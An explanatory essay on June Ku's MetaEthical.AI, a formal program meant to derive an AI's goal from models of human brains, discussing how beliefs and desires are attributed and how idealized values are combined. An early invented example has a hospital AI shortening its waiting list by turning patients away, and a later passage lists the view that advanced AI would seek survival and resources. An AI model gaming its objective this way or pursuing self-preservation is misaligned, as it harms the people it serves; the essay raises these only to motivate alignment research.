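# MetaEthical.AI: June Ku's formal specification of an ethical goal for AI

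## What MetaEthical.AI is and what it takes as given

MetaEthical.AI is a formal specification of an ethical goal for an artificial intelligence. June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, published it in October 2019 as a computer program written for an imaginary computer of unlimited power. The program takes in a description of the physical world and of the adult human brains in it, and returns a utility function, which is a ranking or scoring of outcomes that represents what an agent prefers. Ku claims, more or less, that an AI with this utility function would have the goal we ought to give it.

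Ku wants to solve the problem that a machine needs its goal in precise terms, since it cannot fall back on what its designers had in mind. As an invented example, suppose a hospital sets a capable AI to shorten its waiting list. A human manager would know that turning patients away does not count, but the AI ranks outcomes only by the length of the list, so an empty list is a success however it came about. The hospital can add rules against turning patients away and falsifying the records, but there is no obvious point at which the rules are complete. In the post that introduced the project, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku writes that human values are complicated in ways we do not notice and that "missing just one dimension can lead to very undesirable outcomes". One omission can matter that much because a powerful optimizer will give up any amount of something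 its ranking leaves out for a slight gain in something the ranking includes.

Ku's program contains a theory of what makes an answer to a moral question correct, rather than a list of principles about things like honesty or suffering. The AI is to work out the answers from that theory and the facts.

### Metaethics, metasemantics and extrapolated volition

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. LessWrong's *Metaethics*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, illustrates the distinction with bank robbery. Whether one ought to steal from banks to help the deserving poor is an ordinary moral question, while what sort of fact could settle it is a metaethical one. The answers listed in EA Forum's *Metaethics* include moral naturalism, the view that moral truths reduce to natural facts about the world, and non-naturalism, the view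 that they are truths of an unusual kind, perhaps like those of mathematics. Ku describes the metaethics behind the program as reductionist, which puts it closest to naturalism. The relevant natural facts are about brains, particularly the standards that people implicitly apply when they decide what to value.

Metasemantics is the study of what makes a thought or word mean what it does. A metasemantic theory explains, for example, why a pattern of brain activity is a belief about rain rather than about wet streets or nothing at all. Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, describe moral metasemantics as explaining how our moral thought and talk are about certain properties. Ku needs a metasemantic theory because the program starts from physical descriptions of brains, and it must work out what a person's brain states are about before it can determine what that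 person values.

Philosophers disagree about what moral words refer to, and the answer affects how to write the program. Schroeter and Schroeter's *Metasemantics and Metaethics* describes several positions. Traditional realists hold that "morally right" picks out one property and that all competent speakers refer to it, while contextualists hold that the reference shifts with the speaker's context. If the realists are right, understanding one brain well enough might in principle be enough to find the property. If the reference varies from person to person, a program has to examine each brain separately and then combine the results. Ku's program takes this second approach. Ku doubts that any norms bind all agents, but expects considerable overlap among humans.

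Ku's reliance on metasemantics is also open to question. Hambly and Yeo claim that arguments from a metasemantic theory to a conclusion about what is right or wrong fail to transmit justification from premises to conclusion. If they are right, the output of Ku's program could still be correct, which is what Ku needs; it does not have to be persuasive. But someone would have to decide whether to trust the theory before building an AI around it, and that person could not treat the program's moral verdicts as independently established merely because the program had derived them.

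Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known earlier proposal of this general type. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2004 that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. Like Ku, Yudkowsky leaves the content of morality for the AI to work out. But his proposal is in prose and relies heavily on phrases such as "would want", which Ku tries to define in terms that a machine could process.

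### Why Ku wrote it

Ku had worked on metaethics long before the literature on AI safety took shape, and had come to feel able to explain a reductionist view to other philosophers. The writings of Yudkowsky and of Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave Ku a reason to treat the work as urgent. Ku lists the views common in their circle: human-level AI may well arrive this century, and perhaps much sooner than experts predict; an AI as intelligent as its makers could take over the work of improving itself; survival and resources would help almost any advanced AI achieve its other goals; greater intelligence does not guarantee better ethics; and companies have an incentive to cut corners on safety to reach the market first.

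Ku does not argue for any of this, and holds that a reader can reject all of it and still find the theory worth having. On this view, the code is a notation. Philosophers have long put theories into mathematical logic to remove vagueness, and a programming language with a clear meaning can do the same. Ku also complains that people in technical fields tend to apply their tools while a problem still needs conceptual work, and that the philosophers who may already have done that work do not know how to formalize it.

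Ku describes philosophy as either conceptual analysis, which turns an unclear question into a well-defined empirical or mathematical one, or reasoning about what we ought to do, feel or believe. MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to apply conceptual analysis to that kind of reasoning.

### "AIXI for Friendliness"

Ku sums up the project in the slogan "AIXI for Friendliness". "Friendliness" is Yudkowsky's old term for the property of an AI that is good for humanity. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent receives observations and rewards from an environment that it does not know. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it has seen so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight.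 It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting. No computer can carry this out, because the sum runs over infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. AIXI is still useful as an exact statement of what a practical learning agent would approximate.

Ku does not develop the slogan beyond one line, but the natural reading is that MetaEthical.AI should be to good goals what AIXI is to intelligence. Ku's utility function would also fill a gap in AIXI, which specifies how an agent should pursue reward but not what the reward should be for. Ku's program returns a goal and leaves another system to pursue it, so it is not itself an AI.

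MetaEthical.AI is less idealized than AIXI in one respect and more idealized in another. Ku says that the only uncomputable element in the code is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest would need an absurd but finite amount of computation. But Ku's program starts with a finished model of the world, whereas AIXI has to learn about its environment from scratch. A commenter on the first post thought that the assumptions made the approach "practically unworkable", as with AIXI, but allowed that it might still serve as a model of the ideal, which is roughly the status the slogan implies.

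### The two idealizing assumptions

Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The stated purpose is to reduce the philosophical problems to "merely" engineering ones. A definition of human values that had to run on a real computer would have to include shortcuts, and if it gave a bad answer, nobody could easily tell whether the definition or a shortcut was wrong. With the two assumptions, any remaining fault is in the philosophy. Ku adds that our civilization may not be trustworthy on philosophical questions, but it is quite good at making progress on technical problems once they are well defined.

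Ku does not expect anybody to meet the assumptions. When a commenter suggested that an AI could infer preferences from many kinds of data about people, Ku agreed that a scaled-down version would rely on such heuristics and approximations, but replied that the AI would still need an accurate concept of what it is approximating. This seems right, because better data would only bring an AI with the wrong target closer to that target. But the reply does not show that the scaled-down version would be close to the ideal, and the two assumptions are not relevant to that question.

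Ku has tended to picture the model coming from an oracle, though whole-brain emulations would probably be enough for the brains. "Low-level" means that the model describes physical states and how they cause one another. Nothing in it is labeled "belief" or "wants coffee", so the assumption does not answer the philosophical question. However, the program does receive the brains already picked out from the rest of the world, and the world already divided into variables. Ku acknowledges the second point, saying that the initial version takes the ontology (the inventory of what there is) from an oracle or from whatever model the AI has inferred.

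Because only adults contribute utility functions, the interests of children and animals count only to the extent that adults' idealized values take account of them.

### Causal models

The input takes the form of a causal model. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku says that this notion comes directly from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the standard mathematics of cause and effect. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and internal variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the other variables.

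Take a barometer (again an invented example). Let *low* be 1 when the air pressure is low and 0 otherwise, let *needle* be 1 when the barometer needle has dropped, and let *storm* be 1 when there is a storm. With *u* as the background variable that stands for the wider weather, the equations are:

- *low* = *u*
- *needle* = *low*
- *storm* = *low*

In any record of past days, the needle and the storm are perfectly correlated, so the record alone can't show whether the needle causes the storm. We can use the model to find out. To represent somebody pushing the needle down by hand, we replace the second equation with *needle* = 1. On a fine day *u* is 0, so *low* is 0 and *storm* is still 0, which means that pushing the needle doesn't change the weather.

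Ku needs this capacity because the program has to work out how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, nearly all of which the brain will never receive. A recording of the brain's activity, however detailed, covers only the inputs that occurred.

The program takes a causal Markov model, which Ku calls "a convenient model for generating a causal model", rather than a causal model itself. A Markov model, as the term is usually used, gives a system's next state as a function of its present state alone, perhaps with some element of chance. If the needle and the storm depend on the pressure an hour earlier, one rule covers every hour, and applying it over a day generates a causal model with 72 equations, 24 for each variable. A brain involves so many variables and moments that writing the rule once is the only sensible course.

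### The top-level function

Ku's main function has the name `metaethical_ai_u`. Its arguments are `w`, the world, and `bs`, a set of brains, and the world and each brain are causal Markov models. It returns a single utility function by way of these stages:

1. Match each brain to the decision algorithm it implements, which is a description of the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief), preferences and decisions instead of bare physical states.
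2. From the decision algorithm, derive the brain's rational utility function: the values it would reach by deciding better by its own standards, without unrelated distortion.
3. Translate those values out of the brain's own concepts and into the events in the world that the concepts refer to. Ku calls the result "extensional".
4. Apply a social welfare function, a rule that combines several utility functions into one.

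In compressed notation, which is not Ku's, the whole specification is

*U* = *W*({ *E*(*R*(*D*(*b*)), *w*) : *b* in *bs* })

where *D* finds the decision algorithm, *R* the rational utility function, *E* the translation into events in the world *w*, and *W* the combined ranking. The third stage is there for the sake of the fourth. One person's concepts are states of one brain and another's are states of a different brain, so there is nothing to compare until both sets of values concern the same outcomes.

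### The code and its documents

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language whose basic objects are sets. A programmer can define the set of all members of *S* that meet some condition in almost the same way a mathematician would write it. Ku partly apologizes for the choice. The alternatives were a philosophical treatise, with each step justified to the standards of the profession, or a paper in conventional mathematical notation. Ku was familiar with programming but had little experience writing mathematical papers and no institution to help. Since set theory is the common language of mathematics, Ku regards the content as essentially the same as it would be in conventional notation, with the added benefits of a compiler to check for errors and a console for trying out very abstract functions.

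The work is demanding to read. The site, metaethical.ai, presents the open-source code interspersed with philosophical comments, alongside an outline of key concepts that Ku drew from the most important comments. Each call to a procedure links to its definition, which often includes a short explanation, and where Ku's own justifications are thin, the site links to other people's. The material has no set reading order. Ku concedes having worked mainly on solving the problem and much less on communicating the solution.

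Ku produced the later documents largely to make up for this. Ku posted the introduction on LessWrong on 8 October 2019, and by late November had a draft of a more readable version, an outline of about 4,800 words with headings that expand to show more detail. Ku released it unpolished, in time for a question session on 4 December 2019 with the AI and Philosophy working group at the University of California, Berkeley. On 29 April 2021, Ku posted a 25-minute talk that spends more time on the intuitions than on the technical details. It includes questions from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher known for work on how an AI might learn human preferences.

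That talk is the latest post on MetaEthical.AI in Ku's LessWrong profile as of July 2026. The profile also lists *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, which is on a different subject.

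## Step one: finding beliefs and desires in a brain

Ku's program receives each brain as a causal Markov model, and from this it has to find the decision algorithm that the brain implements. A decision algorithm is a tuple, or ordered list of components. According to the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* and Ku's comments on it, a decision algorithm covers at least:

- credences, which have to fit any causal models that the brain itself represents
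- a first-order utility function, and decisions about what to do
- higher-order utility functions, and decisions about what to value or how to decide

At this point the components are pure syntax, and Ku deals with their meaning afterwards. The program may establish that a brain gives some symbol a credence of 0.9 and a high utility before it establishes what the symbol stands for.

### When a brain implements an algorithm

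An implementation function maps brain states to states of the decision algorithm. Ku requires that two routes from a brain state to a decision always arrive at the same result. One route lets the brain move forward physically and then interprets the state it reaches. The other interprets the present state and then runs the algorithm. Let *T* be the brain's transition rule, *g* the algorithm's, and *f* the implementation function (the letters are not Ku's). For a brain without randomness, the condition is

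*f*(*T*(*s*)) = *g*(*f*(*s*)) for every brain state *s*.

Suppose *f* interprets a pattern of neural firing as "believes it is raining and wants to stay dry", and the algorithm moves from that state to "decides to take an umbrella". Then the brain's physics must turn that pattern into one that *f* interprets as deciding to take an umbrella. Many physical states can map to the same decision state, so a difference in one neuron's firing need not change the decision state.

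The condition has to hold for every state to block Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Ku takes the account of when a physical system implements a computation from the philosopher David Chalmers, who was answering Putnam. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) illustrates Putnam's argument with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. If we count s1, s3, s5 and s7 as A, and s2, s4 and s6 as B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. If having a mind just means running the right automaton, Putnam's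 argument implies that the rock has a mind. The same kind of mapping would let an interpreter attribute any desires at all to a brain.

Chalmers replies that the mapping only records what happened. For the rock to implement the automaton, any state that counts as A would have to lead to one that counts as B, however the rock came to be in the first state. The rock would also have to follow the automaton's rules for states that never come up on this run. Putnam's rock fails because slightly different conditions around it at 12:03 could have put it in a state that the mapping does not cover. Ku's program can apply Chalmers's test because it has a causal model of the brain and checks the brain's responses to all possible inputs.

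Chalmers goes on to show that the test is still weak for simple automata. Any system that contains a clock (a part that steps reliably through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever somebody sets it) implements every automaton that has no inputs, given a suitable mapping. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), Chalmers had developed the account for combinatorial-state automata, whose states consist of several separate parts. These are much harder to match by accident, because the mapping has to get each part and its effects on the others right.

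In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop disputes the appeal to what would have happened. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton passes through on one run. Whatever that implies about minds in general, a trace is not enough for Ku's purpose, because what people want depends largely on what they would do in situations that never arise.

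A more awkward problem for Ku is that one brain may implement several algorithms. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that on accounts such as Chalmers's, a single system can implement, at the same time, automata that would have different minds. If so, the implementation condition can rule out some interpretations but may not leave only one.

### Ranking the interpretations

Ku therefore looks for the algorithm that best satisfies several further criteria. It should greatly compress the brain's causal transitions, so that a description of the brain using the algorithm is much shorter than a list of which state follows which. Ku measures length by Kolmogorov complexity. This criterion gives another reason to reject Putnam's mapping, which compresses nothing. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that by Putnam's logic the integers 1, 2, 3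 and so on "implement" any computation, one step per integer, but that such a mapping only lists the computation's steps.

The algorithm should also be probabilistically coherent. If it assigns rain a credence of 0.7, it should assign 0.3 to no rain. Its credences should fit the causal models it represents, too. For example, someone who understands that low pressure moves the barometer needle should not expect a storm after pushing the needle down by hand.

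Instrumental rationality means choosing what best serves one's utility function, given one's credences. Ku asks for it at both orders. At the first order, a person who wants to stay dry and expects rain takes an umbrella. At the higher order, a person whose standards favor caring less about status decides what to value accordingly.

Finally, the algorithm should be ambitious, meaning it should explain as much as possible. Otherwise, an interpreter could describe a single reflex as perfectly rational and describe the rest of the brain only in terms of physics.

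Coherence and instrumental rationality together make up most of what Ku calls charity. Ku combines Chalmers's account with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting something's behavior by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation and acts rationally on them. For example, we might predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would save its queen. Ku uses Chalmers's account to determine whether a brain really has the structure of a given algorithm, and Dennett's to help identify which algorithms describe things with beliefs and desires.

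### Why simplicity is not enough

A toy example (the numbers are invented) shows what charity has to do. A small creature lives in a tank with a lamp at one end. Its brain has two cells, *eye* and *fin*, each of which is on (1) or off (0). Light from the left turns *eye* on, and light from the right turns it off. At each step *fin* copies the previous value of *eye*. The creature turns left when *fin* is on and right when it is off. This is the whole transition table:

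| Present state (eye, fin) | Next state, light on left | Next state, light on right |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 |

The table has eight entries of two bits each, so it takes 16 bits to write down. Now describe the creature as a decision algorithm that believes what its eye registers and chooses a direction. Apart from that general format, we need only two more bits. One bit records whether light or dark scores 1, and the other records whether the creature picks the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring direction. (The format would itself take more than 16 bits, so the saving becomes real only in a larger brain.) Here are two of the possible interpretations:

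| Interpretation | What scores 1 | Which direction it picks | Extra bits | Table entries reproduced | Choices that serve its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | light | higher-scoring | 2 | 8 of 8 | all |
| Bungler | dark | lower-scoring | 2 | 8 of 8 | none |

The seeker wants light and pursues it well, while the bungler wants darkness but pursues it so badly that it always ends up in the light. The two interpretations are equally simple, and no observation of the creature could favor one over the other. But an AI trying to help the creature would turn the lamp up if it accepted the first interpretation and switch it off if it accepted the second.

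Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this happens generally. (Stuart Armstrong is the researcher who questioned Ku in the 2021 talk.) They imagine an observer who knows an agent's policy π, meaning what the agent does in every situation. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the agent's biases. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit.

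The usual remedy, preferring the simplest pair, fails here. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* treats its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so the pair with exactly opposite desires fits just as well. Writing the two minus signs takes only a few more bits, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the original.

Some of the simplest pairs are absurd in other ways. In one, the agent wants nothing and acts as it does anyway. In another, it is perfectly rational and wants to take exactly the actions it takes. In a third, it wants to avoid those actions and fails every time. Describing any of these pairs takes little more than stating the policy, and no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because the pair has to generate it.

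Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't claim to prove it, that any realistic account of a person is longer. People pay different amounts for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every such bias, so a preference for simplicity would count against the realistic account.

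Their observer sees only what the agent does, while Ku's program has access to the inside of the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this access can help. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be judging his hand by his confidence. Her call fits both explanations. If we could see that her brain estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and that she calls when the estimate exceeds one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would have to know that the brain's symbols for "cards" and "chance of winning" mean those things.

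Access to the brain does not remove the problem of opposite wants either. If a decision algorithm satisfies the implementation condition, it still does after we reverse the sign of every utility and replace "choose the highest" with "choose the lowest", because we have changed only the labels. Something other than structure and simplicity has to rule out the bungler.

### Is charity justified?

Charity rules out the bungler interpretation. The seeker's choices always serve its goal and the bungler's never do, so the seeker scores higher on instrumental rationality and the same on everything else. It is less clear whether Ku is justified in using this criterion. In a forum debate about whether consciousness exists, Ku suggested that if we can interpret someone either as speaking falsely nearly all the time or as often speaking the truth, we need "a compelling reason to attribute the false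 claims". This is a reasonable rule for an interpreter, but it is not yet a reason to think that the charitable interpretation is true.

Ku's functionalism supplies a better defense. It holds that a physical state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays. If a state reliably steers a creature toward light and does nothing else, it is hard to see what could make it a desire for darkness. Preferring the seeker to the bungler is then close to applying the definition of "desire", rather than choosing between hypotheses about a hidden fact. Armstrong and Mindermann would still call charity a normative assumption, meaning a premise about preferences or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. But they hold that everyone who interprets other people relies on such assumptions, so Ku is not unusual in needing one.

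The defense works less well for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the creature has a fault that keeps *fin* off when *eye* is on and *fin* is off. It may want light and make a mistake in that state, or it may want light except in that state, where it prefers to keep turning right. Both explanations fit the table, and each needs two extra bits to pick out one of the four states. Charity favors the second, because a creature with that preference never makes a mistake. An interpreter who considered only charity and brevity would therefore treat every human error as an odd preference.

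*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two researchers behind the Occam's razor paper, argues that the simplest explanation of human behavior, that humans are always fully rational, is wrong. A commenter there describes a person who drinks coffee every day. An AI might infer that the person would rather not drink it and does so because of some limitation. But an AI could also infer that people who have never tried heroin really want it, since they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it, and that they abstain by mistake. Both inferences are consistent with the behavior, but most of us accept only the first as even possible.

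Ku's other criteria help somewhat. When errors have a common cause, compression favors explaining them by a single limitation, such as a short memory, because the alternative is to list thousands of odd preferences. The higher-order utility function also matters, because coffee drinking may conflict with a person's own standards for what to value. But the program attributes those standards by the same criteria, so it could misinterpret them in the same way. The result also depends on how the program weighs compression against charity. If charity counts for too much, the program will find no faults in people, and if charity counts for too little, the program could again interpret them as bunglers.

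### How thoughts get their meaning

Once the program has the syntax, it has to determine what the symbols refer to. Ku's theory starts with sense data, the brain's most basic sensory states. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* states that these "primitively refer to their own occurrence". When the creature's *eye* cell comes on, the resulting state means only that the state itself is occurring. Strictly speaking, the creature has no concept of light, and "wants light" was our shorthand.

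This starting point rules out an interpretation that charity alone would allow, in which the creature wants darkness but always mistakes the lit end of the tank for the dark end. Its beliefs would be coherent, and its choices would be rational given those beliefs. But if a sensory state refers to its own occurrence, it cannot be systematically false, and the interpreter cannot decide that *eye* being on means "dark over there".

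All other content consists of logical and causal combinations of sense data. Logical combinations use operations such as "and" and "not". Causal combinations, such as "the cause of this and that sensory state", let a brain refer to things outside itself. A person who sees a flash and feels warmth can think of whatever caused both, and if a lamp did, the thought is about the lamp.

Ku says the program should attribute a thought about an outside cause only if doing so explains the brain's dynamics and behavior better than attributing a thought about the sensory state alone. This might be the case if, for example, the brain reasons in accordance with the axioms of Pearl's causal models. Suppose a device could produce the sensation of a warm fire without any fire. Someone whose desires concerned only the sensation would have no reason to refuse it, but someone who refuses because they expect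 to freeze while wearing it is reasoning about a cause that can be absent even when its usual effect is present.

Philosophers call this approach neo-descriptivist because it holds that a thought refers to whatever fits a description in the thinker's mind. On the rival causal theory, a thought refers to a thing because of the thinker's actual causal connection to it. Ku argues against relying on reference alone by comparing the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may well pick out the same animals but differ in meaning because they have different intensions. A term's intension is roughly a function from possible worlds to what the term refers to in each one. In a world where some animals had hearts but got rid of waste without kidneys, the phrases would pick out different animals.

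An intension does not depend on which world is the actual one. Ku thinks this makes intensions suitable for explaining behavior in terms of processes inside the brain. Two people who each reach for a glass they think holds water do so for the same reason, even if one glass holds gin. The program can therefore work out intensions from the brain model and then use the world model to find what they refer to.

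### The thermostat objection

A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk doubted that the inside of a brain could determine so much, and had suggested treating preferences as part of our model of a person instead of as something in the person. Ku suspected a deeper worry that beliefs and desires don't really exist in the world, and replied that physical states do count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role.

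The commenter then asked what the right role could be, given that desires are about the outside world. In one kind of thermostat, a metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. We cannot tell what the thermostat's goal is until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. To tell whether two such thermostats had consistent goals, we would need to know what each was connected to. The commenter thought the same was true of people. A superintelligence that first came across a human with an artificially stimulated pleasure center might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it first came across humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be much the same in both cases.

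Drawing on the theory of reference, Ku answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that more complex ones come to refer to outside things through the way they reason. Ku thought the commenter was assuming a causal theory of reference.

This does not fully answer the point about the thermostat. Even if its states refer only to the bend of its own spring, we still need to know what the switch controls before we can say which way the thermostat is trying to bend the spring. The tank creature has the same problem. If we crossed the wires to its fins, the same brain would steer it away from the light.

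Human brains are different because they represent what their actions do. Someone who turns up a dial to get warm believes that the dial controls the heating, and Ku's program could find that belief in the brain. If the dial controls the air conditioning, the person has a false belief but still wants to be warm. The two humans in the commenter's other example are not a serious difficulty either, since the program considers how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, not only those in its present surroundings. The internal workings of very simple systems may not be enough to determine their goals, but Ku's program takes only adult human brains.

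The commenter denied holding a causal theory. They argued instead that Laplace's demon, a being with perfect knowledge of the physical world and unlimited ability to calculate, could predict which button a person will press, and the state of every particle in the person's brain, without mentioning a belief or a desire. Ku had said that we should attribute a content when it gives a better explanation, and the commenter asked, "better explanation for whom?" The exchange ended with the commenter saying they would want to tell the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

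Ku could fairly reply that the criteria do not mention an observer, so anyone who applies them will get the same result. But the demon might compress a brain's transitions very well using the laws of physics and a map of the atoms. Ku's program finds desires because it considers only explanations in the form of a decision algorithm, and that restriction reflects what human interpreters care about. Measuring compression also involves a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and that somebody could design a language in which a favored interpretation is one character long.

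The commenter is therefore right that "better" means better by standards that somebody has to supply. I don't think this is a refutation, though, because an AI can aim at the right target even if the demon would not have picked that target for itself.

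## Step two: idealizing each person's values and combining them

The first step gives Ku's program a decision algorithm for each brain, describing what the person currently believes and wants. Those wants may come from haste, habit or prejudice, so the program next works out the brain's rational utility function. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines this function as what the brain would come to value by making "more optimal decisions", without unrelated distortion.

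The decisions in this definition are about what to value or how to decide. Suppose a father writing his will wants to leave most of his money to his older daughter. That preference belongs to his first-order utility function, and signing the will would be a first-order decision. Then he realizes that he favors her because she takes after him, and he thinks this is no reason to care more about one child than the other. The standard he applies here belongs to his higher-order utility function, which scores ways of valuing his daughters rather than ways of dividing his money. If that standard leads him to care about them equally, he has made a higher-order decision, and a good one by his own standard. An optimal decision, in Ku's sense, maximizes higher-order utility.

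A commenter asked what this utility consists in, and suggested happiness, meaning, money or the minimization of prediction error. Ku declined to choose. The theory specifies how the AI should identify a person's higher-order utility function, but is neutral about what the function contains. Ku personally suspects that human standards amount to some version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises general principles and judgments about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together. The father took a small step of this kind when he revised his judgment about his daughters to fit a principle.

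In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku added that our conscious desires and first-order views don't matter very much unless the standards we implicitly appeal to in reflection endorse them. The father may feel his preference for the older daughter very strongly, but that doesn't give it more weight.

### Simulating the ways a person could develop

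Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and operate on them directly, which would be the simplest method if a brain stored its standards as a list of rules. Ku gave this up after concluding that the brain is too messy, and that "we can only simulate many continuations and aggregate them". A continuation is one way a simulated agent could develop from its present state. The father, for example, may have no rule about favoritism stored in his brain. His standard may show only in how he responds to the right question, in which case the program has to simulate someone asking him.

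The final specification is to simulate all possible continuations of the agent and apply a social welfare function to their utility functions, giving each continuation a weight that depends on three things:

- optimality of prescriptions, or how well its decisions about what to value satisfy the higher-order standards
- agential identity, or how far it has avoided distortion, meaning changes in values that satisfying those standards did not produce
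- likelihood

Ku's specification includes a check for agential identity because of the change of method. A simulation has to put the brain in some set of circumstances, which will have their own effects on it. Without the check, Ku says, the program might uncover the dispositions of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion" rather than the person's own.

This invented example has three continuations of the father. In the first, he thinks about his friend's question and comes to care equally about his daughters. In the second, an illness dulls his feelings for both of them. He carefully applies his standards to the feelings he has left and decides that his sailing club matters most to him. In the third, he never thinks about the question again. Ku's summary lists the three weights but gives no formula for combining them, so this example assumes they are multiplied.

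| Continuation | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | 53% |
| Falls ill | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 18% |
| Carries on | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 29% |

We can treat each possible father's share as his votes. The father who reflects ranks equal shares first, then a larger share for the older daughter, then the club. The father who falls ill puts the club first and equal shares second. The father who carries on puts the older daughter first and equal shares second. Equal shares beat favoring the older daughter by 71% to 29%, and beat the club by 82% to 18%. The rational utility function therefore ranks equal shares highest, even though the father is more likely to carry on as he is than to reflect.

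Without the weight for agential identity, the illness gets 49% of the votes, and equal shares narrowly beat the club. Without the weight for optimality, the father who carries on gets 65%, and the older daughter gets most of the money.

Multiplying the three scores gives no votes to a continuation with an identity score of zero. If we added the scores instead, such a continuation could still have a good deal of influence. In the example, the sick father would keep a quarter of the votes even if he had become a complete stranger.

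Likelihood is the hardest of the three weights to justify. Some such weight seems necessary, because "all possible continuations" includes an enormous number of bizarre ones. But suppose the father is busy and has only a 5% chance of reflecting, a 30% chance of falling ill and a 65% chance of carrying on. With the other scores unchanged, the continuation in which he carries on now gets 55% of the votes, and the program's output is that his rational values favor the older daughter. That seems wrong, because Ku's definition concerns what he would value if he decided better, and how likely he is to do so should not affect the answer. To avoid this result, the program would have to penalize poor decisions much more steeply than the example does, or measure likelihood only among continuations in which he decides well.

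### Bias, taste and distortion

The same commenter asked how the program could tell a distortion from a rational value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku had mentioned noise, biases and mere associations as sources of distortion. If the program needed a list of biases, someone would have to decide what belongs on it, and that person's values would affect the result.

Ku replied that the examples are not part of the specification. A distortion is any change in values "not governed by satisfying higher-order decision criteria", so the program identifies it by its cause. The father might come to care equally about his daughters because he rejects favoritism, or because the illness has left him caring little about either. The resulting values could be identical, but only the second change is a distortion.

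This is a good answer to the charge that Ku needs a list. It also protects more of a person's tastes than the commenter feared. Agential identity compares a continuation with the agent's present state, so a taste the agent already has is not a distortion, however it arose. Someone who loves opera only because a grandmother played it on Sundays will keep that love unless their own standards count against it. An existing prejudice is not a distortion either, so the program can remove it only through the optimality weight. Ku says that distortion is not meant to cover all irrationality. It corrects for one part of what Ku calls the "parliamentary procedure", the need to simulate the brain in particular circumstances.

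However, changes of mind often have mixed causes. A novel may move a reader to tears and also give the reader a reason to care about prisoners. The program has a causal model of the brain, so it can check whether the reader would have had the same change of mind without the tears, or without the standard that made the reason count. But if neither would have been enough alone, the program needs a rule for how much of the change to attribute to each.

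Deception is another difficulty. If a skilled liar convinces the father that his younger daughter has been stealing from her sister, he may come to care less about her by applying his standards perfectly to a false belief. None of the three weights is specifically for true beliefs, so this continuation could score well unless the program measures optimality against the facts rather than against his beliefs.

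### Why should the standards have authority?

Ku's procedure lets a person's standards overrule the person's other wants. Philosophers have disputed the justification for this since the 1970s. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. His unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to, and he wants the second desire to win. Frankfurt thinks that when the addict takes the drug anyway, the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own will moved him.

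Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. Adding it to the addict's conflict gives us one more competing desire, and we still need a reason why that one should prevail. A third-order desire would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, but Watson found this arbitrary. On Watson's own view, authority comes from people's judgments about what is worth doing or having, which are usually about courses of action rather than about their own desires.

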